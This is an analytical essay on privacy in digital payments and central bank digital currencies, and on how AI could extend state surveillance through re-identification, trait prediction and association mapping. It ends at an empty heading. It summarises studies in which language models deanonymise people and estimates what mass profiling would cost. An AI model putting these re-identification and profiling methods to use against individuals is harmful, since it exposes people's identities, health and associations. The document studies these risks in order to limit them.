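# Privacy in digital payments as a precedent for limiting AI-enabled state power

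## How digital payments create records, and what a state can do with them

Digital payments are transfers of money by card, phone or computer. Unlike cash, they go through banks and payment firms, which record them and can refuse to process them. Police ask banks for account histories, and ministries order banks to stop serving particular people. Work on privacy in digital payments tries to limit these government powers through law, technical design, or both. Cryptographers have worked on the problem since the 1980s. Central banks took it up later, when many began to consider issuing a digital counterpart to cash.

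AI-enabled state power is a government's ability to use AI to observe people, draw inferences about them and act on them at a scale that once required many cooperating officials. To do this, a government needs records to analyze and points at which to intervene, and payment systems provide both. Engineers have spent four decades designing payment systems without these features, so there is some experience to learn from.

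### One purchase by card and one in cash

Suppose a customer uses a chip card to buy 30 euros of medicine at a pharmacy. The pharmacy's terminal sends a request to the pharmacy's bank, which passes it through a card network to the customer's bank. That bank checks the account and approves the payment, and the two banks settle the 30 euros afterwards. Each firm learns something different. According to Mastercard's *Global Privacy Notice*, the network receives the account number, the merchant's name and location, the date and the total, and generally does not need the cardholder's name. It may collect more for fraud prevention and disputes, including the items purchased. The customer's bank issued the card, so it can link the account number to the customer's name.

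If the customer pays with banknotes, no message leaves the shop.

| Who | What they learn from the card purchase | What they learn from the cash purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Card number or a stand-in for it, amount, time, place, the medicine | A face, amount, time, place, the medicine |
| Pharmacy's bank | Card number or a stand-in, pharmacy, amount, date, place | Later, a deposit of the day's takings |
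| Card network | Account number, pharmacy, amount, date, place | Nothing |
| Customer's bank | Customer's name, pharmacy, amount, date, place | An earlier withdrawal of cash |
| Government | Whatever it can obtain from the firms above | Nothing, unless police trace the notes |

A 2020 Bank of Canada staff note rated eleven payment technologies from 0 (least private) to 3 (most private), according to what each party can see. A chip card scores 0 on everything against the customer's own bank. Against the government, it scores 3 for the account balance, 1 for the identities of payer and payee, and 0 for the amount. No agency takes part in the purchase, so the low scores presumably reflect what officials can get from the firms that do. Cash scores 3 against everyone except the payee, against whom it scores 2 for the payer's identity, the same as the chip card. The two customers are therefore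 about equally private to the pharmacist, and the difference is in what other parties, such as banks and the government, can see.

Cash can be traced. Auer, Böhme and colleagues list the ways police can do it in *Mapping the Privacy Landscape for Central Bank Digital Currencies*: serial numbers, marked bills, fingerprints, cameras at cash machines, and the reports that regulated businesses file on large cash transactions. Large sums in small notes are also expensive to move and guard. But each tracing method takes separate effort for each case, and none produces a searchable history of everyone's purchases.

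### Central bank digital currency and the two-tier model

Money in an ordinary bank account is a debt that the bank owes the customer. With a retail central bank digital currency (CBDC), the central bank owes the debt. *Advancing in tandem* (Illes, Kosse and Wierts, 2025), a survey of 93 central banks, describes a retail CBDC as a digital version of cash that households and firms can use for everyday payments. A wholesale CBDC is only for banks and other financial institutions.

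The Bahamas, Jamaica and Nigeria had launched retail CBDCs by the end of 2024. *Central Bank Digital Currencies* (Nijsse and Pinto, 2026) cites a looser count of ten countries where citizens can use one, including China, India and Russia. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, counted 41 pilot projects in May 2026 (cited in Nijsse and Pinto, 2026), compared with 49 in July 2025 (Axios, *CBDC pilots in 49 countries*, 2025). Some central banks have scaled back their retail plans. The Bank of Israel paused its retail project in November 2026 to concentrate on wholesale uses, according to the fintech blog post *Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (20261124)* (kiffmeister, 2026).

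Few central banks want to open an account for every resident and run the whole system alone, though in principle they could. In *Central Bank Digital Currencies* (2025), Tang and Si compared 26 systems and found that the two-tier model was the most common. In this model, banks and payment firms deal with customers, while the central bank issues the money and settles payments by making the final transfer. About two thirds of the central banks that Illes and colleagues surveyed are considering distribution through commercial banks. The digital euro, which could arrive from 2029 according to the Bundesbank's *The digital euro* (2026), would also use the two-tier model.

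In a two-tier payment at the pharmacy, the customer's phone might send an instruction to the intermediary that provides the digital wallet. The intermediary, which already knows who the customer is, would check the instruction and forward it to the central bank, which would then move 30 euros from one ledger entry to another. Depending on the system's design, those entries could carry names, codes or only a running total for each intermediary.

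Of the eleven technologies in the Bank of Canada note, the "tiered ledger" system is probably the closest to a two-tier CBDC. It scores 0 for keeping balances private from the government, while the chip card scores 3. For privacy from payment providers such as card networks, however, the tiered ledger scores 3 on every item. A country that moved from cards to this kind of currency would take information away from card companies and give some of it to the state.

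### Customer identification and anti-money-laundering rules

An intermediary must identify a customer before opening an account. It checks an identity document, records an address and, if the customer is a company, establishes which people own it. This duty is usually called "know your customer". It is part of the anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which also require the intermediary to watch for payments that are unusual for the customer, keep records for years, check names against sanctions lists, and report suspicions to a government unit, usually without telling the customer. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the common standards, which Nijsse and Pinto describe as binding on national CBDC designs in every jurisdiction.

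The rules exist for serious reasons. A fraud victim's bank can follow stolen money only if somebody identified the holder of the account where it was sent. Tax inspectors compare what people declare with what they receive. Terrorist groups may move small sums, so investigators care less about the amount than about who paid whom. Sanctions work only if banks can recognise the people on the list. All of these purposes require knowing who paid or was paid, and it is hard to predict which payments will matter. Auer and colleagues give the example of a $20 payment at a gas station, which is worthless in a tax case but critical when the payer is an abduction suspect on the run.

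AML rules therefore make private firms observe their customers for the state. Cash mostly escapes this because no firm stands between payer and payee, so the duties apply where cash enters and leaves the banking system. Auer and colleagues expect the same of any very private digital currency, which is a reason not to judge its privacy by the payment protocol alone. They expect regulators to demand more record-keeping at its entry and exit points, which could create a shadow archive with worse security and less public scrutiny than the payment system itself.

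### What "private" can mean

Policy papers often don't specify which kind of privacy they are discussing. Nijsse and Pinto reviewed 67 papers on CBDC privacy and found that 33 never define the word. The pharmacy purchase helps show how the kinds differ.

Confidentiality keeps unauthorised people from reading a record. If banks encrypt a payment message, an eavesdropper can't read it, but every firm authorised to read it still can. Nijsse and Pinto reserve "privacy" for protection against inappropriate use by people with authorised access. This protection matters more for limiting a state, since a state can usually authorise itself.

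Pseudonymity replaces the customer's name with a stable label, as in "account 4417 paid the pharmacy 30 euros." A card network ordinarily sees roughly this much. The label links all the customer's purchases, and the customer's bank can look up the name behind it at any time. Tang and Si describe CBDC designs in which intermediaries hide their customers behind virtual addresses, but the institution and the regulator still know which address belongs to whom.

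Unlinkability means that an observer cannot tell that two events belong to the same person. Say the customer withdraws 30 euros in digital coins in the morning and spends them at the pharmacy in the afternoon. The bank knows who made the withdrawal, and in the evening it sees coins arrive from the pharmacy. If the system is unlinkable, the bank cannot match those coins to the customer's withdrawal.

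Anonymity means that an observer cannot pick the payer out of a group of possible payers, which cryptographers call the anonymity set. It is a matter of degree and depends on what other people do. If 10,000 people withdrew identical coins that day, the customer is one of 10,000 possible payers, but if only three did and one of them lives across the street from the pharmacy, the customer has little anonymity.

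Nearly every design uses two cryptographic tools, encryption and digital signatures. Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. It cannot make a payment by itself because, as Nijsse and Pinto point out, the recipient of an encrypted coin cannot be sure of now owning it. Digital signatures solve that problem. The customer keeps a private key, publishes a matching public key, and uses the private one to sign the message "pay the pharmacy 30 euros". Anyone with the public key can then verify that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it. But the public key is a stable label, so a customer who signs every payment with the same key is pseudonymous at best.

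### Soft and hard privacy

Encryption protects a record only from people without the key, so privacy depends partly on who holds the key. Auer and colleagues call privacy "soft" when authorised parties can read certain payment records under defined circumstances, restrained by access controls, limited retention periods, audits and courts. "Hard" privacy relies on cryptography, secrets that users guard themselves and perhaps tamper-resistant hardware, and leaves no room for human discretion. It would prevent a bank from looking up a customer's pharmacy purchase, whereas under soft privacy the bank only promises not to do so without good reason.

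Auer and colleagues mostly favor soft privacy. They argue mainly that a hard system must fix the conditions for revealing a payment when it encrypts the data, so criminals can read those conditions and plan around them. If payments above some amount lose their privacy, for example, a launderer can split a large payment into many small ones. Laws can adapt to such tricks, unlike a cryptographic rule already in force. They add that the cryptography for conditional privacy is young, and that flaws have kept appearing for almost 30 years even in TLS, the far simpler protocol that secures web connections. They prefer a compromise with a soft core and a hard shell, in which one custodian can decrypt records, answers justified requests, leaves an audit trail, and deletes the keys to transaction records after, for example, six months.

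This case is strong where the state is stable and the threat comes from criminals, but weaker where the state is the threat. The authors concede that unauthorised reading leaves no trace and cannot be reversed. They suggest the central bank as custodian only "for countries in which these conditions are immutable". The conditions are a public-interest mandate and an institution that citizens can trust, and no country can guarantee that these will never change.

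Some central bankers are experimenting with designs that protect privacy more strongly. In October 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published an update on Project Aurum. *Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (20261013)* (kiffmeister, 2026) describes the prototype as building privacy into the architecture rather than relying on institutional safeguards alone. Central banks can adjust the prototype's parameters to suit their policy, so the strength of the privacy presumably still depends on whoever sets them.

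### Observing, inferring and acting

A government can do three separate things with a payment system. It can observe, by obtaining the record of the pharmacy purchase. It can infer something nobody recorded, such as a chronic illness, from monthly visits to the pharmacy and parking charges at a clinic. It can act, by having the card refused, the account frozen, or the money restricted to certain uses. A safeguard against one of these may not prevent the others. For example, a state that cannot see any purchases can still freeze a wallet.

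AI matters to all three because it can do work that officials used to do. If a clerk needs half an hour to read one adult's payments for a month, a country with 50 million adults needs about 176,000 full-time clerks to read everyone's. Few governments would pay for that, and each clerk could leak, stall or refuse. Software that reads the same statements removes most of the cost and most of the people. It can help a state observe people by matching records across databases that spell names differently. It can also help a state act against them by choosing whom to block and revising the list every hour, and a payment network can carry out each block without an official visiting anyone.

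This argument has limits, because banks screened payments with automatic rules long before modern AI, officials in repressive states have often cooperated willingly, and an arrest still takes police officers. It is not possible to say precisely how much the need for officials ever restrained states. The direction of change is clearer, since Auer and colleagues note that techniques for profiling people from payment data improve and become cheaper over time. These techniques can also be applied to old records, so a purchase that nobody had time to examine this year may be easy to examine in ten years.

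### Privacy from whom

The customer at the pharmacy has several possible adversaries. The intermediary knows the most and can use its data commercially, for example in credit scoring. The central bank has little reason to sell data, but depending on the system's design, it may hold a ledger of the whole country's payments. Police want suspects' records and may need a judge's approval to get them. Auer and colleagues observe that police also value bulk access to payments that nobody has disputed. Intelligence agencies collect whatever they can, and domestic rules do little to constrain them because they work across borders.

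Privacy is hardest to protect from a later government, which inherits its predecessor's ledgers, keys and staff and can change the law that restrained them. Records collected under careful rules remain readable under the new government's rules, unless someone deleted them or nobody could ever read them. Even hard privacy reliably protects only past payments, because a new government can order a redesign of the private system or ban it.

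The institutions that would have to accept a limit on their power are mostly the ones that design it. Nijsse and Pinto place central banks, governments and regulators among the groups with the most power over CBDC design and the strongest institutional interest in oversight, while citizens care most about the privacy of their transactions and have the least direct say. This raises the question of whether law, cryptography or hardware can restrain a government that controls the payment system and later wants to remove the restraint. It also raises the question of whether what works for payments would work against a government that uses AI to watch and control people.

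## What AI can learn from payment records

A government can draw three kinds of inference from payment records. Re-identification matches unnamed records to the people who made the payments. Trait prediction uses people's purchases to guess whether they are pregnant, diabetic or out of work. Association mapping uses transfers and shared habits to work out who knows whom. A government that can read its banks' files already has the names, so traits and associations would probably interest it more. Re-identification matters where a law or a technical design has removed the names.

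### Putting names to nameless card records

*Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015), the best-known study of re-identification in payment data, analysed three months of credit card records from 1.1 million people and 10,000 shops in one country. Each record held a customer code, the shop, the day and the price, with no name or account number. In the paper's example, an observer knows that Scott went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant on 24 September. If only one customer code fits both visits, it must be Scott's, and the observer can read the rest of his purchases.

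To measure the risk, the researchers drew a few shop-and-day pairs at random from each person's record and checked whether anyone else's record contained the same pairs. They called the share of people with no match the "unicity" of the data. With four pairs, unicity was 90%. Knowing the approximate price of each purchase raised unicity by 22% on average. When the researchers grouped shops into clusters of 350, widened each date to a 15-day window and kept only rough prices, four purchases singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten still singled out more than 80%.

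*Supplementary Materials for "How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization"* (2015) objects that unicity is just uniqueness under a new name. In a sample, someone who is unique among 1.1 million cardholders may have the same pattern of payments as a person whose records are missing, so a match is only conclusive if the observer knows the target is in the data. But a government could hold everyone's records, and then a unique match would be conclusive.

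The attack also works outside the laboratory. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) reports that three tweets placing an Australian state politician at railway stations on particular days were enough to identify his card in a published set of travel-card records. Researchers still use payment data with the names removed. The card records in *Consuming Values* (2026) cover about 20% of US consumption from 2008 to March 2023, and each card's purchases are linked together.

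### Collecting the outside facts

In 2015 an observer usually had to collect facts like Scott's bakery visit by hand. Language models can now gather them from what people write. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and handles, then gave a summary of each person's posts to a language model with web search. The model correctly identified 226 people (67%), misidentified 25, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

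The authors then tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Language models summarised each person's posts, a similarity search shortlisted 100 accounts, and further models chose one and rated their confidence. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of answers were right, the system found 45% of the matches. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. The authors acknowledge that these users were probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide, because they had linked their accounts openly.

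*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested how often AI models could identify people from interviews. Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit, and their best models named 47–48% of the subjects. In 1,250 real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%, though the true number may be higher because they had no list of the subjects' identities to check against. Ordinary redaction did little to help. After they masked names and other named entities in a sample of interviews that had been identifiable, at least one model could still identify the subject in 85% of them. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes AI agents reconstructing identities from cues that identify nobody on their own, and warns that safeguards against this can make the agents worse at legitimate work.

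Officially proposed anonymisation measures can fail too. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) describes an attack on Google search data prepared under measures that the European Commission had proposed. The researchers re-identified numerous people, some of them from searches in which they had typed their own names and asked about themselves.

None of these experiments started from payment records, but extending them to such records would take little more work. A card history without names is a list of places and dates, and people mention places and dates in their posts. If a model extracts four places and their dates from someone's posts, de Montjoye's method can use them to look for that person's card history. It is an open question how often the whole process would succeed.

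### Predicting traits

Banks and card networks now train general-purpose models on raw transaction histories, much as AI companies train language models on text. Visa, Revolut, Nubank and Featurespace have done so, according to *CADENCE* (2026). Some of these models combine data from many banks. The one in *Open Banking Foundational Model* (2025) uses data from about 10 million accounts at 10,000 North American institutions.

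*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Visa trained on about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders to predict what each cardholder would do next. Its prediction for the type of merchant was right 43% of the time, and its top prediction for the specific merchant was right 14% of the time. That 14% is impressive given how many merchants there are, though any single prediction was likely to be wrong. The model was also 111% better than Visa's existing system at detecting abnormal behaviour, on an internal measure that Visa does not disclose. Visa had tested the model offline and was still working towards full deployment.

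Revolut, a financial app, trained its PRAGMA model on 26 million user records containing 24 billion events, including what customers tapped in the app. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained to fill in hidden parts of these records. The trained model condenses a customer's history into a list of numbers. An analyst with known examples can then fit a simple formula to those numbers to predict something new, usually in a couple of minutes. With some further training, the model beat Revolut's earlier credit-scoring system by 130% on one measure, but the company publishes only relative figures, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate it is. The model's speed in adapting to new predictions matters most for state power. A bank that built such a model to predict loan defaults could use it almost as easily to predict party membership, if someone supplied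 enough known party members.

Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (*From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, 2026) built a system that profiles tens of millions of people for a major Japanese bank, which already uses it for marketing. Bank staff used to read customers' transactions and write short descriptions by hand. Now a language model examines each common type of payment once, such as money sent to a music school, and suggests what it implies about the payer. The system then applies those suggestions to every customer who made that type of payment. About 50,000 payment types cover most of the transactions. Staff can search for customers with a phrase such as "education-focused parent of a school-age child".

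Mitsuhashi and colleagues estimate that having a language model profile customers one at a time costs between a tenth of a cent and one cent each. At that rate, profiling all 50 million adults in the country that would need 176,000 clerks would cost $50,000 to $500,000. The researchers' own method costs about 300 times less. A state could afford to repeat the profiling every week, although a quick profile by a model is not equivalent to half an hour of a clerk's attention.

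The accuracy is much less impressive. The authors have not published accuracy figures for the bank, but they tested the method on the Amazon purchases of several thousand Americans who had also answered a survey. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random person with a trait above a random person without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The method scored 0.78 for pregnancy, 0.62 for diabetes and 0.53 for smoking, and it could not reliably detect divorce or job loss.

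Berke, Pentland and colleagues did far better with simple models in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025). Using the purchases of 4,248 US customers, they scored above 0.8 for diabetes and above 0.9 for gender. The two studies' samples and methods differ, so their scores are not strictly comparable. A likely reason for the gap is that the language model had to guess from general knowledge, while Berke and colleagues could fit their models to people whose traits they knew. A government with tax, health and benefits files could also fit models this way for many traits. But both studies used lists of products, and a bank usually sees only the shop and the amount.

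Mitsuhashi and colleagues left sexual orientation out of their system on ethical grounds, but nothing in their method would prevent another operator from adding it.

### Mapping associations

Payment records can reveal a person's associates through direct transfers, such as rent, loans, or a share of a restaurant bill. Shared habits can also suggest a connection, such as two cards used at the same café within a minute of each other every Thursday. Neither method requires names, as long as each account keeps the same label over time.

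The BIS Innovation Hub, the technology arm of the Bank for International Settlements, tested a version of this with the Bank of England in Project Hertha. The Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* (2025) reports the results. The team simulated 1.8 million bank accounts, 308 million transactions and 2,000 money-laundering schemes. The simulated payment system's model used only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a pseudonym for each party, yet it found 39% of the illicit accounts. Banks that knew their own customers well found 44%, or 49% when they also used the payment system's risk scores.

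The project team presents the result as good for privacy, because the model relies on network patterns and needs no personal data. But the result also weakens the case for pseudonyms as a limit on government, because the network stays visible and police who identify one account can follow its links to others. The evidence is limited, since the data was synthetic and the team designed the simulated crimes itself, with help from experts. The model also needed confirmed past cases to learn from, and without them it found only 6% of illicit accounts.

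### What governments are known to use

Project Hertha was an experiment, and the Japanese system belongs to a private bank. Less is public about governments' own use of AI on financial data. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six government systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, chosen as examples of surveillance, predictive policing or information control. One of them, the Dutch system SlimmeCheck, concerns welfare applications. Sania, Ziosi and Barez warn that the evidence has gaps because such systems are often covert. In both democracies and autocracies, they found that police or political authorities had taken over administrative data for their own purposes, and that staff followed the rules so loosely that human oversight meant little. These findings are evidence about how governments treat sensitive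 records in general, but they do not show that any of these governments runs a model like Visa's on its citizens' payments.

A government may not need such a model. In 2022, depositors at troubled rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan tried to travel to a protest. Local officials reportedly stopped them by switching their Covid health codes to red (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*). That would have required only a list of depositors and a way to change the codes.

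### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a government screens the payments of 10 million people for 1,000 organisers of an illegal opposition movement. Its model correctly flags 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 990 organisers and 99,990 other people, so only about 1 in 100 of the people flagged is an organiser.

Anastasopoulos and Lian use this kind of arithmetic to argue that AI cannot give autocrats the control they want. Any system that scores people needs a threshold, and a regime that sets it low will harass many innocent people and create grievances, while one that sets it high will miss real opponents. Project Hertha shows the same trade-off in payment data. Only 5% of the 500 accounts its model rated riskiest were false alarms, but when the model flagged enough accounts to catch 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of the flags were false.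 About 1% of all accounts in that project were illicit, which made them a hundred times more common than the organisers in the example.

The paper's conclusion that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events" is too strong, because the arithmetic depends on the false-alarm rate, which better models and additional data can lower.

| Screening 10 million people for 1,000 targets | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
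|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 99% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |
| First row, then an independent second check that is equally accurate | 980 | 1,000 | 49% |

A result from Lermen and colleagues seems to avoid this problem, but their test was too small to establish it. They estimate that even if only one profile in 10,000 had a true match, their method could find about 9% of the true matches, with 90% of the matches it named being correct. It would do this by naming no match for most people. In the example, it would find 90 organisers and flag only 10 innocent people. The estimate relies on a test with about 5,000 profiles that had no true match. For 90% of its matches to be correct at that rarity, the method could wrongly match no more than about one such profile in a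 million.

A repressive state might not care much about precision. The first screening in the example turns 10 million people into a list of about 101,000 that still contains nearly all the organisers. At half an hour per file, 355 clerks could read the whole list in a month. Checking it with a language model would cost $100,000 to $400,000, at the $1 to $4 per person that Lermen and colleagues paid. The table's last row assumes that the second check is independent of the first, but a second model that reads the same payments will often repeat the first one's mistake, because whatever made an innocent person look suspicious is still in the records. To do better, the checker needs other evidence, such as messages or location data, and a state that watches its people closely may have plenty of it.

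The state could also punish everyone on the list without checking. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect this to backfire, and point to the Chinese protests of November 2022, which preceded the end of the zero-Covid policy. But lockdowns hurt whole cities at once and gave people a shared grievance. If 100,000 people scattered across a country lose a loan or a job offer without explanation, they may never discover that they have anything in common. Their account of Iran also suggests that a regime can survive bad surveillance. Street cameras did not stop women from defying the dress code or millions from protesting in January 2026, and the government stayed in power through mass killing.

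All of this concerns searches for unknown opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI works well when the state already has a suspect, and for sorting leads that officials then review. Payment records suit both uses. A government that has arrested one organiser can look for who sent her money, which is a far narrower search than looking through 10 million people for those who seem disloyal.

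### Whether fear spoils the data

Anastasopoulos and Lian's second argument does not depend on rare events. Frightened people hide what they think, so a model trained on their behaviour learns from false signals. Once citizens work out which words or movements attract attention, they avoid them, and the model becomes outdated. Officials also distort the data, leaving out bad news when their superiors demand stability and inflating the number of threats when their superiors demand vigilance. The ruler ends up with scores that look precise but make citizens seem more loyal, and officials more diligent, than they are.

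It is less clear how well this applies to payments. People can praise a government they hate without giving anything up, but they can't stop paying for food, rent and transport, so most of a payment history stays accurate. The few purchases that reveal someone's politics, such as a donation or a bus ticket to a protest, are also the easiest to make in cash. While cash remains available, fear would therefore remove the most useful records first, although a customer who suddenly starts withdrawing banknotes stands out. If cash disappeared, people would have to give up these purchases or ask someone else to make them.

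Distortion by officials may be the more serious problem for a regime. Project Hertha's model depended heavily on confirmed past cases. For political crimes, security officers with arrest targets confirm the cases, so a model trained on their files would learn which people the officers prefer to arrest.

### Chilling effects

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear that someone is watching. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, a 2026 essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, draws on a book by Jon Penney to explain that the effect is stronger when surveillance feels personal, when people are unsure what will count against them, and when the watcher has authority over them. The essay argues that AI combines all three because it automates judgments that once required human analysts. Its main concern is that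 surveillance will hinder slow moral change. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana use became acceptable partly because people could experiment with them while they were still illegal, and both would have been hard to conceal from someone reading a bank statement.

The essay offers history and a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure how much behaviour changes. The protests in China and Iran show that fear of surveillance has limits, at least once anger is widespread. They are weak evidence about smaller decisions, such as whether to subscribe to a critical magazine or pay a therapist by card, where people can easily hold back without anyone noticing.

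Surveillance can have a chilling effect even when the model is inaccurate, because, as Anastasopoulos and Lian note, people censor themselves when they think someone might be watching. The fear that corrupts a government's data therefore also helps the government control people. Anastasopoulos and Lian recommend publicising the systems' errors to reduce this fear. A citizen who learns that 99 flags in 100 are wrong may decide that the system is a bluff, but the policy could backfire if the citizen instead concludes that innocent people are at risk too and starts paying cash at the pharmacy.

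## Access controls on financial records that governments can already reach

Governments usually limit these uses of financial data through access control, the main part of what Auer and colleagues call soft privacy. Banks and agencies collect the records, then laws and passwords determine which officials can open a file, for what purpose and for how long.

The United States has run a system of this kind since 1970, and its auditors publish unusually detailed figures on how officials use it.

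### How American banks report to the government

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to file a currency transaction report for a cash transaction above $10,000 in one day, even if nobody suspects wrongdoing. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the bank verifies the identity of whoever brought the money and collects details of the person on whose behalf they brought it. The bank then sends the names, addresses and taxpayer numbers to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury.

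An owner who knows about the limit might deposit $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime, and the bank should respond by filing a suspicious activity report. Banks file these when a transaction may involve money laundering, tax evasion or another offence. The bank decides whether to file, but the incentives favour filing. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists more than $1.3 billion in penalties for breaches of the Act.

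In that year, banks and other firms filed 21.5 million currency reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. The Cato Institute (2026) counts about 28.7 million reports in total, or 78,000 a day, including a few smaller categories such as reports on foreign accounts.

No judge reviews these reports before the government receives them. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court removed most of that protection from bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Federal agents who suspected Mitch Miller of running an untaxed whiskey distillery had subpoenaed his records from two banks, which did not tell him. The Court ruled 7–2 that he had no legitimate expectation of privacy in them, because they were the banks' own business records and a depositor takes the risk that a bank will pass information to the government.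 Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that customers do not really volunteer the information, because nobody can take part in modern economic life without a bank account.

After the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that the Fourth Amendment does not protect customers' bank records, Congress restored some protection with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. The Act generally requires federal agencies to notify customers before obtaining their bank records, but it exempts the reports that banks must file under the Bank Secrecy Act. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history but left *Miller* in place. The limits on reading Americans' financial reports therefore come mostly from statutes and agency rules, which are easier to change than the Constitution.

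### Who searches the reports

FinCEN keeps the reports in one database. An agency that wants direct access signs an agreement on how it may use them, and its staff can then search the whole database by name, date of birth or other details. In fiscal 2025, 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies had access to FinCEN's search tool, and users ran about 2.5 million searches with it. A few federal agencies also download the data into their own systems, where they can combine it with other files. These agencies ran another 61.4 million searches on their own systems, about 96% of all searches.

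FinCEN's tool records who opens which report, but nine agencies had agreements to download the data in March 2023. GAO found that FinCEN required these agencies to log their own use of the data but did not track that use.

The tool's own access records are also incomplete. Users can read some fields of a report on the results screen without opening it, and the tool doesn't record this. They can also download up to 5,000 reports in one session, and the records don't show which ones they read. Until FinCEN changed systems in June 2024, its policy was to keep currency reports accessible indefinitely.

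FinCEN has been more careful with a newer database of the people who own or control companies. GAO (2026) describes a five-phase plan for giving agencies access.

Officials open very few of the currency reports. Firms filed more than 167 million from 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's tool in that period. In 2023, the only year for which GAO could also count reports opened in the agencies' own systems, the share was less than 3%. Suspicious activity reports may also go largely unread. BuzzFeed News, which helped publish a 2020 investigation based on a large leak of these reports, cited sources who said officials never read most of them.

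A low opening rate is weaker protection than it sounds, because each search checks a name against the whole database and the rate counts only the reports that someone then opens. GAO found that 52% of reports naming more than 50 people or businesses were opened in 2023, compared with 2.3% of all reports, probably because reports with more names match more searches.

A shortage of readers has also protected the information in unread suspicious activity reports, but AI could end that shortage. Mitsuhashi and colleagues expected that profiling a bank customer with a language model would cost at most one cent. At that price per report, a model could process a year's suspicious activity reports for $48,000. Long reports would cost more, but not enough to deter a government.

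The leak also shows that rules about who may read a file do little to stop an authorised reader from copying it. Natalie Edwards, a senior FinCEN official, had permission to read the suspicious activity reports that she went to prison for giving to a BuzzFeed journalist.

### Whether the reports are worth collecting

Police and tax investigators value the reports. An estimated 91% of the agencies that GAO surveyed called currency reports important to their investigations or prosecutions, and 47% searched them in every case as standard practice. The reports can reveal accounts that investigators did not know about, or identify the person who carried cash for a business. Criminals also split their deposits to avoid the reports, which creates new evidence. According to FinCEN, the FBI arrested 5,957 people in fiscal 2025 who had links to some kind of report under the Act. That year FinCEN also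 helped freeze $182 million that fraudsters had stolen and return $95.5 million of it to victims, through a programme that shares financial intelligence with other countries.

It is harder to know how many of those arrests depended on a report. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, searched the database in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025. They found at least one report on the main suspect in almost 89% of the cases they opened, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report. According to FinCEN, nine in ten of those investigations started from a suspicious activity report and about one in eleven from a currency report, so currency reports prompted about 1% of all investigations. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants much less financial reporting, puts the figure at 9.2%, apparently because it mistook currency reports'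 share of the 11.7% for their share of all investigations.

The case for collecting so many currency reports looks even weaker given the alternatives investigators describe. About 90% of agencies told GAO they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said this would have been about as efficient. Yet 76% thought a higher reporting threshold would harm their work. These answers are compatible because agencies pay nothing for the reports and so have little reason to give them up.

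Besides waste, critics object to the loss of privacy and the risk of political misuse. Brito (2019), in *The Case for Electronic Cash*, argues that a society without cash leaves people no way to opt out of surveillance. *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024), a report from a Republican-led investigation in the House of Representatives, alleges that banks gave customer data to federal agencies without legal process, and that federal law enforcement used search terms such as "MAGA" and "TRUMP". The investigators had a partisan interest in these findings, but a government led by either party could misuse this kind of access.

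Harper (2026), in *A Law Enforcement Paradigm for the New Form of Money*, considers the whole system poor value and constitutionally doubtful, and would replace mass reporting with a channel for police to send questions to the people and firms involved in payments. The United States already has something similar for banks. Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, an agency with credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism can ask thousands of financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for a named suspect. FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests in fiscal 2025, covering 6,883 suspects, and received 64,259 positive responses.

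In GAO's survey, about two thirds of agencies said they could have used requests instead of currency reports, but only a quarter said requests would have been similarly efficient. Requests also work best when the police already have a name. They would be less likely to reveal a suspect nobody had thought to ask about, which is the most plausible argument for collecting reports in advance.

### Thresholds that move

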